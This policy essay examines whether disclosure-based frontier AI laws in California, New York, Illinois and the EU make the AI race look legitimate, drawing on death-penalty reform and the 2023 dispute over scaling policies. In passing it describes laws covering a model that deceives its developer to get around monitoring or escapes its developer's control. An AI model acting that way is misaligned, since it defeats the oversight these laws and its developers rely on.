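# The charge that modest AI regulation legitimizes the frontier AI race

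## What do today's frontier AI rules require, and what do they leave alone?

Frontier AI regulation is the law governing companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Union began applying rules for general-purpose models in August 2025, California enacted the first American frontier AI law the following month, and New York and Illinois have since passed their own. These laws mostly require companies to disclose information, such as how they test for severe dangers and which accidents have happened. They don't limit how capable a model may be or how quickly its successor may follow.

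Many people who worry about advanced AI see such laws as a useful start, but others think they are worse than nothing. These critics argue that a company that files its reports can present building ever more powerful AI as supervised and responsible, while continuing exactly as before. Whether they are right depends partly on what the laws contain.

### Frontier AI and the race to build it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because that set changes as the technology improves, it is hard to define in a statute, so the American states use the amount of computing that goes into training a model as a proxy. All three state laws define a "frontier model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, counting both the original run and later rounds of training.

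Companies that develop frontier AI models compete to build the best one first, and governments, especially those of the United States and China, treat a national lead as a strategic asset. This competition, called the race, pushes each participant to move faster than it otherwise would.

Competition can reduce safety work. Suppose two equally able developers finish training on the same day, and each can spend either one month or three testing and repairing its model before release. If both take three months, neither gains an advantage and both products are safer. But if one releases after a month while its rival keeps testing, it has the market to itself for two months and gains customers and revenue. A developer that expects its rival to release early has just as much reason to do the same. So each has a motive to cut testing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither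 did.

Developers' motive to stop testing early has limits, since they also lose customers when a model fails in public. A law that required every developer to test for the same three months would remove most of the advantage of stopping early. None of the laws described below does that. They let each developer choose how long to test but require it to disclose parts of that choice.

### Three kinds of modest rule

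A "modest rule" is a law that requires disclosure, evaluation, audits or incident reporting but does not limit what companies may build or how fast.

Disclosure rules make companies publish facts about their models and precautions. California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to post on their websites a "frontier AI framework" (more generally called a safety framework) that explains how they test their models for catastrophic risk and what they do in response.

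Evaluation and audit rules require someone to examine a model, or the company's handling of it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance with the act's safety provisions.

Incident-reporting rules require a company to tell the authorities when something has gone badly wrong. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives a developer 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

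California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment replacing its text in March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In July 2026 Illinois became the third state to enact such a law and the first to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The European rules form one chapter of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024.

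| Law | Who is covered | What the developer must publish | Deadline for incident reports | Independent audit | Maximum fine | Start | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework; a transparency report with each new model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | Whether to train or release a model, how fast, and what the framework promises |
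| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | None | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds | As in California, plus a summary of the audit and a redacted copy of it | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | Every year | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | As in California; the auditor checks compliance, not whether the model is safe enough |
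| EU, AI Act (general-purpose models) | Providers of general-purpose models; heavier duties for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | A summary of the training data; technical documentation goes to regulators on request | "Without undue delay" | No yearly audit; the Commission may evaluate a model itself | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | Whether to train a model and how fast; no approval before release |

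The three American laws share most of their wording, including the definition of catastrophic risk, on which nearly all their requirements depend. They define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The laws do not cover discrimination, job losses or misinformation.

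The European rules cover more. The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce the risks it finds and protect the model against theft. Of the four laws, this one comes closest to requiring providers to make their models safer, but it applies to models placed on the European market, so a system that a company keeps to itself mostly falls outside it.

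### Which models cross the line

The American laws already cover several models, which exceed their threshold of 10^26 operations. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, cited outside analysts who put a few models above it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Both writers expected other large laboratories to follow soon. Singer was a lead writer of the expert report on which California based its law, so he is not a neutral judge of its merits, but the count of models does not depend on his opinion of the law. In July 2026 the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, counted only a handful of such models and cited a projection of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

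The threshold also misses some risky models. Singer and Phillips-Robins point to models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which fell below it even though the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in tests that they were far easier to hijack than comparable American models. Better training methods could also allow smaller training runs to produce models with dangerous abilities. California has made some provision for this by requiring its Department of Technology to advise the legislature every year from 2027 on whether the definitions still fit.

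The requirements also depend on revenue. A developer above the computing threshold but below $500 million in annual revenue does not have to write a framework. With each model, it must publish a short report that includes facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical incidents, but the penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large developers, so a smaller company would not be fined under them for failing to report.

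### What the company still decides

*SB 53* (2025), an analysis the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators shortly before the final vote, called the bill a "very light-touch approach" and said it sets no particular standards for developers' disclosures. A developer has to explain whether and how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, but it chooses its own danger thresholds and tests and decides how much risk is acceptable.

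All three states also require a developer to follow the framework it wrote. They prohibit materially false or misleading statements about the framework, unless the developer made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Before these laws, a company that dropped a published safety commitment faced no penalty written specifically for that. A company can still change its commitment if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

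Suppose a company's framework requires an internal panel to review test results and approve a release if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. If the panel meets, reads the results and approves the release, the company has complied. An Illinois auditor could confirm that the panel met and had the documents the framework promised. The auditor could also criticize the company's internal controls, since the act calls for a detailed assessment of them, but it isn't the auditor's job to decide whether the panel should have rejected the release. And because the fine is for breaking the company's own promises, a company that promises less has fewer ways to incur it.

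Within those limits, the Illinois audit has some safeguards. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must see unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the act. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises.

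Incident reporting under California's SB 53 is narrow. The theft of a model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the same goes for a loss of control. A model's deception is reportable without any injury, but only if the model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Singer and Phillips-Robins call this a high bar and warn that it may leave governments with less information about future harms. An earlier draft of the bill set a lower bar, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the change among a long series of concessions to the bill's opponents. Later drafts also dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum fine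 from $10 million to $1 million.

Much of what companies report stays out of public view. Large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These matter because a company may rely on a powerful model for months before releasing it. California requires the summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, while in New York the office has to agree to the schedule. The summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. The public gets an annual digest with the names removed, which California must produce from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029.

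### Whether anyone can refuse

No authority in California, New York or Illinois can refuse a company permission to train or release a frontier model. In New York, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file, and Illinois has copied the provision. This resembles a licensing requirement, but the statement only lists the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contact persons, and the New York act gives the office that receives it no grounds to reject it. The penalty for developing a model without a statement is $1,000 a day, plus the unpaid fees.

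The state attorneys general can sue for fines after a violation, but the statutes give them no express power to halt a training run or withdraw a model. At the federal level, Crowell & Moring describe only an executive order that creates a voluntary regime and leaves the director of the National Security Agency to define which models it covers.

The EU's AI Act does not require approval before release either, but it gives the European Commission power over models already on the market. Where necessary, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may fine a provider that ignores the request. These powers apply from August 2026. The Commission cannot stop a company from training a model or offering it outside Europe, but losing a market of some 450 million people is a bigger threat than a $1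 million fine.

California came closer to a substantive limit in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. The bill used the same 10^26 threshold together with a training cost above $100 million, according to the same committee's analysis, *SB 1047*. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and cloud-computing companies to check the identity of certain customers. The bill as passed also barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties. SB 1047 would not have set up a licensing office or limited the speed of development, but it would have let the attorney general ask a court whether a company should have released a model at all, which SB 53 does not.

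California's legislature wrote in its findings for SB 53 that "public trust in these technologies would significantly benefit from access to information" about frontier capabilities, and New York adopted almost the same sentence. Building trust is therefore a declared purpose of both laws. California's findings also mention alerting policymakers and the public to serious risks. A published safety report might serve either purpose, depending on what it contains and who reads it.

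## What exactly is the charge, and who makes it?

Critics fear that disclosure laws will win the public's trust, as California's legislators hoped, and that AI companies will then face less opposition. Testing their charge that modest rules legitimize the race requires a definition of legitimacy and some idea of who grants it.

### Legitimacy and the people who grant it

The sociologist Mark Suchman gave the standard definition in *Managing Legitimacy* (1995). An organization has legitimacy when people generally perceive or assume that its actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" under the norms and beliefs of their society. *Organizational Legitimacy* (2016), a review by Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, including Suchman, leaves out "desirable" because the word confuses legitimacy with status and reputation. Someone may dislike AI companies, or fear their products, and still accept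 the companies as ordinary businesses that the law keeps under control.

Deephouse and colleagues also explain that people often accept an organization in this way because an influential body, such as a state agency, has recently judged it proper. For example, most shoppers never ask whether a long-established food company is safe, while a government agency inspects it regularly. Their inference is reasonable, since the inspector examines what people worry about. Under SB 53 no official judges the model itself, so the same inference would be mistaken.

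Several audiences can grant or withhold approval of frontier AI development. Voters and customers can turn against the companies, and lawmakers can restrict them. Courts may treat a company's compliance with a statute as a sign of reasonable care when victims sue. Investors decide whether to pay for the next training run, and staff can refuse to work on it. These audiences need not agree. A disclosure law might satisfy investors, who mainly want assurance that nobody will shut the company down, but leave the public as worried as before.

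Critics who make the charge are concerned more with the legitimacy of frontier AI development than with that of any one company. A safety report could embarrass the company that published it and still leave readers thinking that frontier development as a whole is under supervision.

### The five premises

The charge combines five separate claims:

- P1: Modest rules leave the pace of frontier AI development untouched.
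- P2: People treat compliance with these rules as evidence that continuing is responsible.
- P3: That belief weakens pressure for real limits, such as a licensing system or a cap on training.
- P4: The race depends on this approval, so losing it would slow the race.
- P5: The harm outweighs what the rules gain by raising companies' costs and producing information.

The conclusion that modest rules are "not enough" requires only P1 and the view that the race is dangerous. A legislator can accept both and still vote for SB 53 as a first step.

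The conclusion that modest rules are worse than nothing depends on all five premises. If P1 is false, the rules themselves slow the race, which critics have to count as a benefit. If P2 is false, compliance reassures nobody. P3 can be false even if P2 is true, because a senator may believe that SB 53 makes companies more responsible and still vote for a licensing bill. If P4 is false, companies would keep racing without approval, perhaps because governments want a national lead, so the approval from a modest rule would make little difference.

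P5 is a comparison. Suppose a country has some chance of adopting real limits in the next ten years, and passing a modest rule lowers that chance by *d*. Let *L* be the value of real limits and *G* the value of everything the modest rule achieves. The modest rule is worse than no rule only if *d* × *L* is greater than *G*.

If real limits would be worth twenty times as much as the modest rule's benefits, the rule does net harm only if it cuts the chance of limits by more than five percentage points. That could easily happen in a country with a 40 percent chance of adopting limits, but not in one with a 3 percent chance, which has only three points to lose. And if the modest rule makes limits more likely, for instance by revealing dangers that alarm lawmakers, *d* is negative and the charge fails whatever the other values are. The numbers are invented, but they show that two people can agree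 about everything a disclosure law does and still disagree about the charge, because only one of them thinks real limits are achievable.

### Who makes the charge

The AI Now Institute, which favours much stronger rules for the technology industry, has come closest to stating the charge in full. In June 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had opposed the ban in a newspaper article and called for a federal transparency standard instead. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, the institute's Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) welcomed his opposition but warned against his alternative. They wrote that weak regulation which "serves to legitimize the AI industry's behavior" and lets business continue as usual would be as harmful as none.

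Their main evidence for P3, the loss of pressure for real limits, comes from facial recognition. In 2019, as campaigners called for bans on police use of it, several technology companies stopped resisting regulation and began to say they supported it. Washington state then passed a law, backed by Microsoft, that prescribed optional audits and consultation with affected groups instead of the ban that many advocates wanted. The episode shows that companies may offer a weak rule when a strong one is under discussion, but not that Washington would otherwise have passed a ban, which P3 requires.

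Brennan and colleagues also stop short of the full charge. They say that weak regulation would be as bad as none, not that it would be worse, and they call disclosure requirements necessary and urgent. They fear a law that requires disclosure but prevents states from demanding more. Their objections to the industry extend beyond the race, and they want rules against profiting from sensitive personal data and against large companies using their market power to shut out rivals.

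A group of privacy lawyers makes a similar argument about a wider set of policies. Hartzog, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Against AI Half Measures*, define a half measure as an action or policy that is not forceful or decisive enough to deal with the risks of AI systems. The four they discuss are transparency, technical improvements such as reducing bias, ethical standards that companies set for themselves, and giving individuals more control over their data. They argue that such measures can fail to protect people while creating the impression that lawmakers "have done enough". They say the technology industry has often turned privacy-law audits and assessments into box-checking, which left its business model intact.

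This supports P2 and P3, but Hartzog and colleagues limit their claim to half measures adopted on their own. They call transparency "foundational and stackable", meaning that lawmakers should adopt it and add stronger duties, such as legal duties of care and outright bans on the most dangerous systems. They thought many of the transparency bills they examined were sound policy. They also repeat a finding that there is little evidence transparency makes people trust the organizations that practise it, and list this among transparency's limits. This is awkward for P2, because if disclosure rarely produces trust, it will not do much to legitimize companies, even if it also fails to hold them accountable.

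Other critics claim only that modest regulation is not enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that transparency alone is insufficient. Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha, who founded a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, complained in *California SB 1047* (2024) that lobbyists had turned that bill from a "watchdog" into a "lapdog". Their complaint was about what lawmakers removed, and it does not imply that the rest of the bill does harm.

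In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) apply the argument to companies' own safety work instead of laws. They argue that companies use evaluations and alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as its developers intend) to steer regulators towards voluntary standards. They cite as an example Anthropic's response to SB 1047, in which Amodei wrote that the science of evaluation was too young for very prescriptive legislation. They claim that the techniques also help companies keep governing themselves, not that they fail to protect anyone. In 2023, critics had a similar suspicion about scaling policies, which were voluntary promises by companies to add safeguards as their models became more capable. If Yew and Judge are right, companies can gain legitimacy from safety work before any law exists, and a modest law might add little to that legitimacy.

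A person can want to stop the race without accepting the charge. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute organized an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In *Michael Kleinman Reacts to Breakthrough AI Safety Legislation*, Kleinman (2025), the institute's head of US policy, applauded the signing of SB 53 as a landmark but added that more work remained.

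The legislators who wrote the modest laws have also sought further action. In a letter his office announced in 2026, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, joined legislators behind the New York and Illinois laws in asking the leading companies for an independently verified agreement. They wanted the companies to act at once instead of continuing to race while governments caught up. This counts against P3, but only a little, because people who devote years to AI safety bills are the least likely to think the problem solved. The charge depends more on their colleagues, who may feel after one vote that they have dealt with AI.

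### Three complaints that sound similar

Critics often combine the charge with the complaint that a weak law can legally block stronger ones. If Congress passes a disclosure law that overrides state laws, California cannot require more even if every Californian wants it to. This harm doesn't depend on changing anyone's beliefs. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project made this complaint about a bipartisan bill in Congress, which she said "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. She considers the state laws weak too, but she wants to keep them. Someone who thought SB 53 was worse than nothing would have little reason to defend it.

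Brennan and colleagues make both arguments in their warning. A legislator can separate them by imagining the same federal law without the clause that overrides the states. The complaint that the law blocks other rules would then disappear, and any remaining objection would have to rest on the belief that disclosure makes the industry look responsible. Their main evidence for that belief is the facial recognition case.

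Opponents of state AI laws often make a different complaint, that regulation protects large companies from smaller rivals that cannot afford to comply. The American Innovators Network's *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward*, for example, warns that regulation could entrench the largest companies at the expense of startups. The Institute for Law & AI (2025) replied that legislators drafted SB 1047, and the RAISE Act as it then stood, to cover only companies that spend more than $100 million on training runs, which very few startups could do. The harm alleged in this complaint is too little competition. A rule that kept new companies out of frontier development might even slow the race by leaving fewer companies in it, so the complaint could be true even if the charge is false.

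Finally, some people think modest rules are useless rather than harmful. They accept P1 but don't think the rules change anyone's opinion. On their view, passing SB 53 only wasted some legislative time, so a supporter of real limits can ignore such laws or try to strengthen them. People who think the laws do harm would say that the same supporter should vote against them.

### The argument from the death penalty

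The fullest earlier version of the charge concerns capital punishment in the United States. Carol and Jordan Steiker, two law professors who want to abolish the death penalty, made it in a 1995 article, *Sober Second Thoughts*, and have since revised it twice.

In 1972 the US Supreme Court struck down the states' death penalty laws because they operated arbitrarily. Many opponents thought they had won. But in 1976 the Court allowed executions to continue if states followed certain procedures, and over the next two decades it built a complicated body of law on how states may impose death sentences. Steiker and Steiker concluded that this law restricted the states very little while giving the impression of close supervision. In *Entrenchment and/or Destabilization?* (2012), they recalled that they had partly blamed this impression for the soaring numbers of death sentences and executions in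 the 1990s.

The reassurance worked on officials as well as on the public. A governor deciding whether to spare a prisoner could assume that the courts had already caught any mistake. Steiker and Steiker (2002), in *Should Abolitionists Support Legislative "Reform" of the Death Penalty?*, cite the decline of clemency as a sign of this. Between 1960 and 1970 the states executed 261 people and granted clemency to 204. Between 1985 and 1995 they executed 281 and granted clemency to 20. Harsher public attitudes toward crime could also have made governors less merciful, so these figures fit the argument but don't prove it.

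The 2002 article separates two ways in which a reform can protect the practice it reforms. In "legitimation", people form a false or exaggerated belief in the fairness of the system. For example, many states were then considering laws to preserve and test DNA evidence. Such evidence can prove innocence in only a few capital cases, mostly those involving rape, and Steiker and Steiker thought the public wildly overestimated how many wrongful convictions the laws could prevent. In "entrenchment", people judge the improvement correctly, but it still makes them more comfortable with the practice and less eager to end it.

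P2 can hold for AI even if no one is fooled. A disclosure law could make frontier development slightly safer, the public could understand exactly how much safer, and pressure for real limits could still fall because people's worst fears had eased. Better public information about SB 53 would correct false beliefs, but it would not prevent this effect.

Steiker and Steiker answer several objections, including that crime explains the whole pattern. Support for the death penalty rose with murder rates in the 1970s and 1980s and fell after those rates dropped in the 1990s. They reply that the timing is imperfect, since crime was already rising before support reached its low point in 1966 and already falling before support peaked in 1994. They add that people who oppose the death penalty usually mention the risk of executing the innocent, not the crime rate. But they concede that the effect of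 legitimation is hard to isolate or quantify. It will be even harder in AI policy, where the laws are newer and there is less data.

Another objection is that abolition may be impossible. If so, a reform cannot delay it, and opponents of the death penalty should support whichever reforms save the most lives. Steiker and Steiker accept this reasoning but believe that abolition is possible, though they admit that they cannot test this. The same objection applies to the country with a 3 percent chance of real limits on AI.

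Defence lawyers object that it is wrong to give up a reform that would save lives now for a larger goal later. Steiker and Steiker answer that a lawyer must never trade away a client's interests, but that a movement has to devote some of its effort to the long term. They also reject opposing all reform so that the system becomes cruel enough for the public to abandon it. They consider this impractical because most successful reforms come from people who want to preserve the death penalty and do not need abolitionists' votes. Similarly, a critic's opposition can affect the outcome in AI policy only where the vote is close, which it was not in Illinois.

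Steiker and Steiker recommend judging each reform separately, and they name three types that should counteract legitimation. The first creates lasting institutions, such as offices of specialist defence lawyers, whose staff will keep looking for faults. The second requires officials to collect and publish information, for instance on the race of defendants, victims and jurors. The third sets a date on which the reform must expire or legislators must review it.

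Steiker and Steiker include disclosure among their remedies, although critics of AI regulation treat it as the problem. But they say the information has to reveal continuing faults. When a study in Nebraska found no significant effect of race on death sentences, a newspaper declared the state "acquitted", even though the study had also found that the victim's wealth and the place of the crime mattered. A report on Washington state had the opposite effect. It revealed that courts had given nearly a fifth of capital defendants a lawyer who had been, or later was, disbarred, suspended or prosecuted, although a state commission had been screening lawyers for capital cases since 1988. Under SB 53, companies write the published reports themselves, and the incident reports, which are more likely to contain bad news, stay confidential.

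The most serious objection to their argument came from their own later work. From 2000 the numbers of death sentences and executions fell sharply for more than a decade, and several states repealed the death penalty, which no state legislature had done since the 1960s. In the 2012 article, Steiker and Steiker concluded that the reforms they had criticized for protecting the death penalty had helped to undermine it. The Court's rules had made capital cases slow and extremely expensive and had produced a specialized body of defence lawyers. Hundreds of prisoners waited on death row with no execution in sight, and juries could choose life imprisonment without parole instead of death. They wrote that these effects had "swamped" any gain in legitimacy.

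They kept part of the original argument. They still thought the reforms had probably supported the death penalty at first, and they found that some older reforms had been designed to do so. In the nineteenth century, juries sometimes refused to convict guilty people because death seemed too severe a punishment, so supporters of executions helped to restrict the penalty to the worst crimes. That made the penalty easier to defend and put little burden on the state. The rules adopted after 1976 differed because they made each death sentence harder to obtain and carry out.

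The comparison gives defenders of modest AI rules some hope, but mostly where the rules resemble those of the later period. Capital cases have a defence lawyer whose job is to contest the state's every step. SB 53 gives no one a comparable role, and in Illinois the developer pays the auditor. New York's new office may come closest, since its staff will read incident reports year after year. Timing is also a problem, because the fall in death sentences began 24 years after the Court allowed executions to resume, and a critic of the AI race can reply that its outcome will be settled in much less time than that.

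## Is complying with a safety law a form of safety-washing?

Opponents of the death penalty had decades to see whether reform protected the practice they wanted to end, while critics of the AI race have had about three years. Most of the critics' evidence concerns promises that companies made before any frontier AI law existed. In 2023 they accused the companies and their allies of safety-washing, and supporters of the promises replied at length. Enough has happened since then to check some of what each side expected.

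### From greenwashing to safety-washing

Environmentalists began to complain of "greenwashing" in the 1980s. A familiar example is a hotel that asks guests to reuse their towels to protect the planet, saves money on laundry and changes nothing else. Washing fewer towels does use less water, but the request misleads guests who take it as a sign that the hotel runs its whole business with the environment in mind.

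In the late 2010s, critics began accusing technology companies of "ethics-washing", meaning that the companies published ethical principles or appointed advisory boards in the hope of avoiding laws. The later term "audit-washing" describes a review that reassures people even though its scope is too narrow, or its auditor too dependent on the company, to find serious faults. Similarly, a company is safety-washing when it makes its work look safer than it is through safety language or gestures that change little.

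People use these words loosely, often for any safety measure they find too weak. A usable test is based on what the company claims, what it does differently as a result, and who outside the company could find out if the claim were untrue. The hotel claims to care for the planet, washes fewer towels, and lets nobody check the rest. A factory is not greenwashing if it claims to have cut its emissions by 30 percent, has installed filters, and shows its readings to an inspector, even if 30 percent is too little. The test leaves out motives because sincere people can make promises that change nothing.

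### The 2023 dispute over scaling policies

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first voluntary scaling policy, which it called a "responsible scaling policy". A week later the testing organization ARC Evals, now called METR, proposed that every frontier developer adopt one. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) says such a policy should state which abilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue.

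One of its examples is a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The developer would have to prevent users from getting that help and prevent thieves from stealing the model's weights. If it could not secure the weights, it would have to stop developing further models with such abilities until it could.

As an exception, the proposal allowed a company to continue in some cases if it believed that its rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would then have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

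Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, called these policies "pauses done right". Anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and Hubinger argued that they should ask companies to write that condition into their policies. In his plan, companies would agree more easily to limits on future models than to an immediate halt, and governments would then make these voluntary limits compulsory for everyone. Eventually, a developer with a model that might be able to seize power would have to show that it understood the model's inner workings before building a more capable one.

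Critics replied that a company which pauses until it is satisfied faces the same competitive pressure as before, and so has a strong incentive to be satisfied quickly. Campos (2023) made the most detailed case in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. Campos, who had worked on AI standards in European and international bodies, compared the policies with ordinary practice in dangerous industries, where a company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable and then shows that the actual risk is lower. For example, American nuclear regulators require a reactor design to have a calculated chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per year.

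The scaling policies named abilities that would trigger extra safeguards, but they did not estimate how likely a catastrophe was before a model reached the trigger or after the company added the safeguards. They also had no systematic method for finding dangers that nobody had listed. Campos called the exception for reckless rivals a "white knight clause" and said it killed the commitments because every company considers itself more responsible than the others.

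Campos also thought the name did harm. He wrote that "catastrophic scaling" might be more accurate if developers could not rule out a 1 percent risk of human extinction. He expected companies to press governments to adopt a weak version of the policies, and officials to accept it because they would struggle to tell it from a strong one. He therefore proposed renaming the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and opening each with a disclaimer that companies had made the promises unilaterally during a race, that nobody could show they were sufficient, and that governments should not adopt them as policy. Each would also refer to a separate document describing the regulation its authors considered sufficient.

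This is an early form of the charge. Campos accepted that companies might improve their safety work, but he expected the policies to do more harm than good because he thought they understated the danger.

Other critics blamed the supporters of scaling policies as well as the policies themselves. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and Gabe wrote that many people in AI safety privately believed all progress towards human-level AI should stop, but publicly praised the policies because a halt seemed unrealistic. They called this lying. They said investors and politicians had repeatedly told them that they were a minority and that even safety experts accepted continued scaling. They also complained that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had used the policies to make a moratorium look like the most extreme position.

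Their post is first-hand testimony for P3, the claim that reassurance weakens pressure for real limits, although it comes from people who were campaigning for a halt. Readers objected to the word "lying". One pointed out that a person can prefer a minimum wage of $20 an hour and still campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. Another suggested that many of the accused didn't believe all progress should stop.

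### What the defenders conceded

Holden Karnofsky had been promoting the policies while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. He is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed the resulting financial interest. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) openly stated the view that Leahy and Gabe accused people of hiding. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on making general AI systems more capable and on building more of the most useful hardware. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI between 10 and 90 percent if developers built such systems soon on the current path.

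But he doubted that a campaign for a pause would produce the pause he wanted. It might lead to a ban in only some countries, or to a ban on large training runs that allowed other improvements and ended in a sudden rush. More people could agree that certain test results would justify stopping, including those who thought such results were far off.

Karnofsky accepted that governments might treat the policies as sufficient, and regulate less or merely copy them into law. He thought this unlikely to do much harm, because lawmakers would treat the industry's promises as a minimum if there was strong political support for regulation, and promises to pause under certain conditions would be a gain if there was little support. He also felt it was wrong to fight an improvement because people might mistake it for enough. One critic replied that if people do mistake a policy for enough, it is not an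 improvement.

Paul Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the idea's design, took the same risk more seriously. In *Thoughts on Responsible Scaling Policies and Regulation* (2023), he estimated that very good policies might cut the risk of catastrophe tenfold. He expected them to make regulation easier, because officials could draw on companies' experience and because the policies would "legitimize the idea that serious precautions can be necessary". He wrote that he would have had "significant reservations" if he had thought they would make regulation harder.

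Christiano also partly agreed with Campos's complaint about the name. Even after a tenfold reduction in risk, he wrote, private companies might be causing a 1 percent chance of extinction, and people could reasonably object to calling that "responsible." He worried the word might create a false sense of security.

Both sides therefore agreed that a useful safety measure can do net harm by making a stronger one less likely. They disagreed, without much evidence on either side, about whether this measure would make stronger ones more or less likely. In the terms of the previous section, Campos thought *d*, the loss in the chance of real limits, was positive and large, and Christiano thought it was negative.

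METR revised its text a month after publication. Readers had worried that it was offering scaling policies as a substitute for regulation, or for an immediate global pause if one were achievable. In the revised version, METR kept the policies' name but said that voluntary commitments will not be enough and that it does not intend them to replace regulation "now or in the future".

### What became of the pause pledge

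The policies spread quickly. Twelve developers published frameworks of this kind after a summit in Seoul in 2024, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. This part went as METR, Hubinger and Christiano had hoped.

GovAI explains that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third major version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The strictest safeguards are now among the recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Anthropic promises to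 follow them only where it can be confident that competitors are doing the same.

Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

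The new version also adds requirements that Anthropic publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, seek outside review of these reports, and maintain a public "roadmap" of safety goals. These goals are "not hard commitments", though the company says it will grade its progress openly. According to Anthropic's log of changes, a further revision two months later gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

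Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, led the revision. He wrote that the company saw a reasonable chance that, within two years, its models would reach levels at which the old policy required protection against government-backed thieves. He saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without a pause, possibly of several years, or something close to one. Anthropic therefore gave up the pledge when it was becoming likely to matter. In replies to comments on his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky said he had always expected fundamental changes and had never relied on a voluntary pause. His 2023 essay supports this, since it emphasized consensus leading to regulation, and METR's proposal had included the exception from the start.

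Many outsiders understood the pledge differently. One commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to a mast, and that he should hold them to it. Karnofsky accepted that people could easily get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. In the same discussion, someone who had supported scaling policies told a longstanding critic that the critic's view had "aged better than mine", while still disagreeing with much of what he said.

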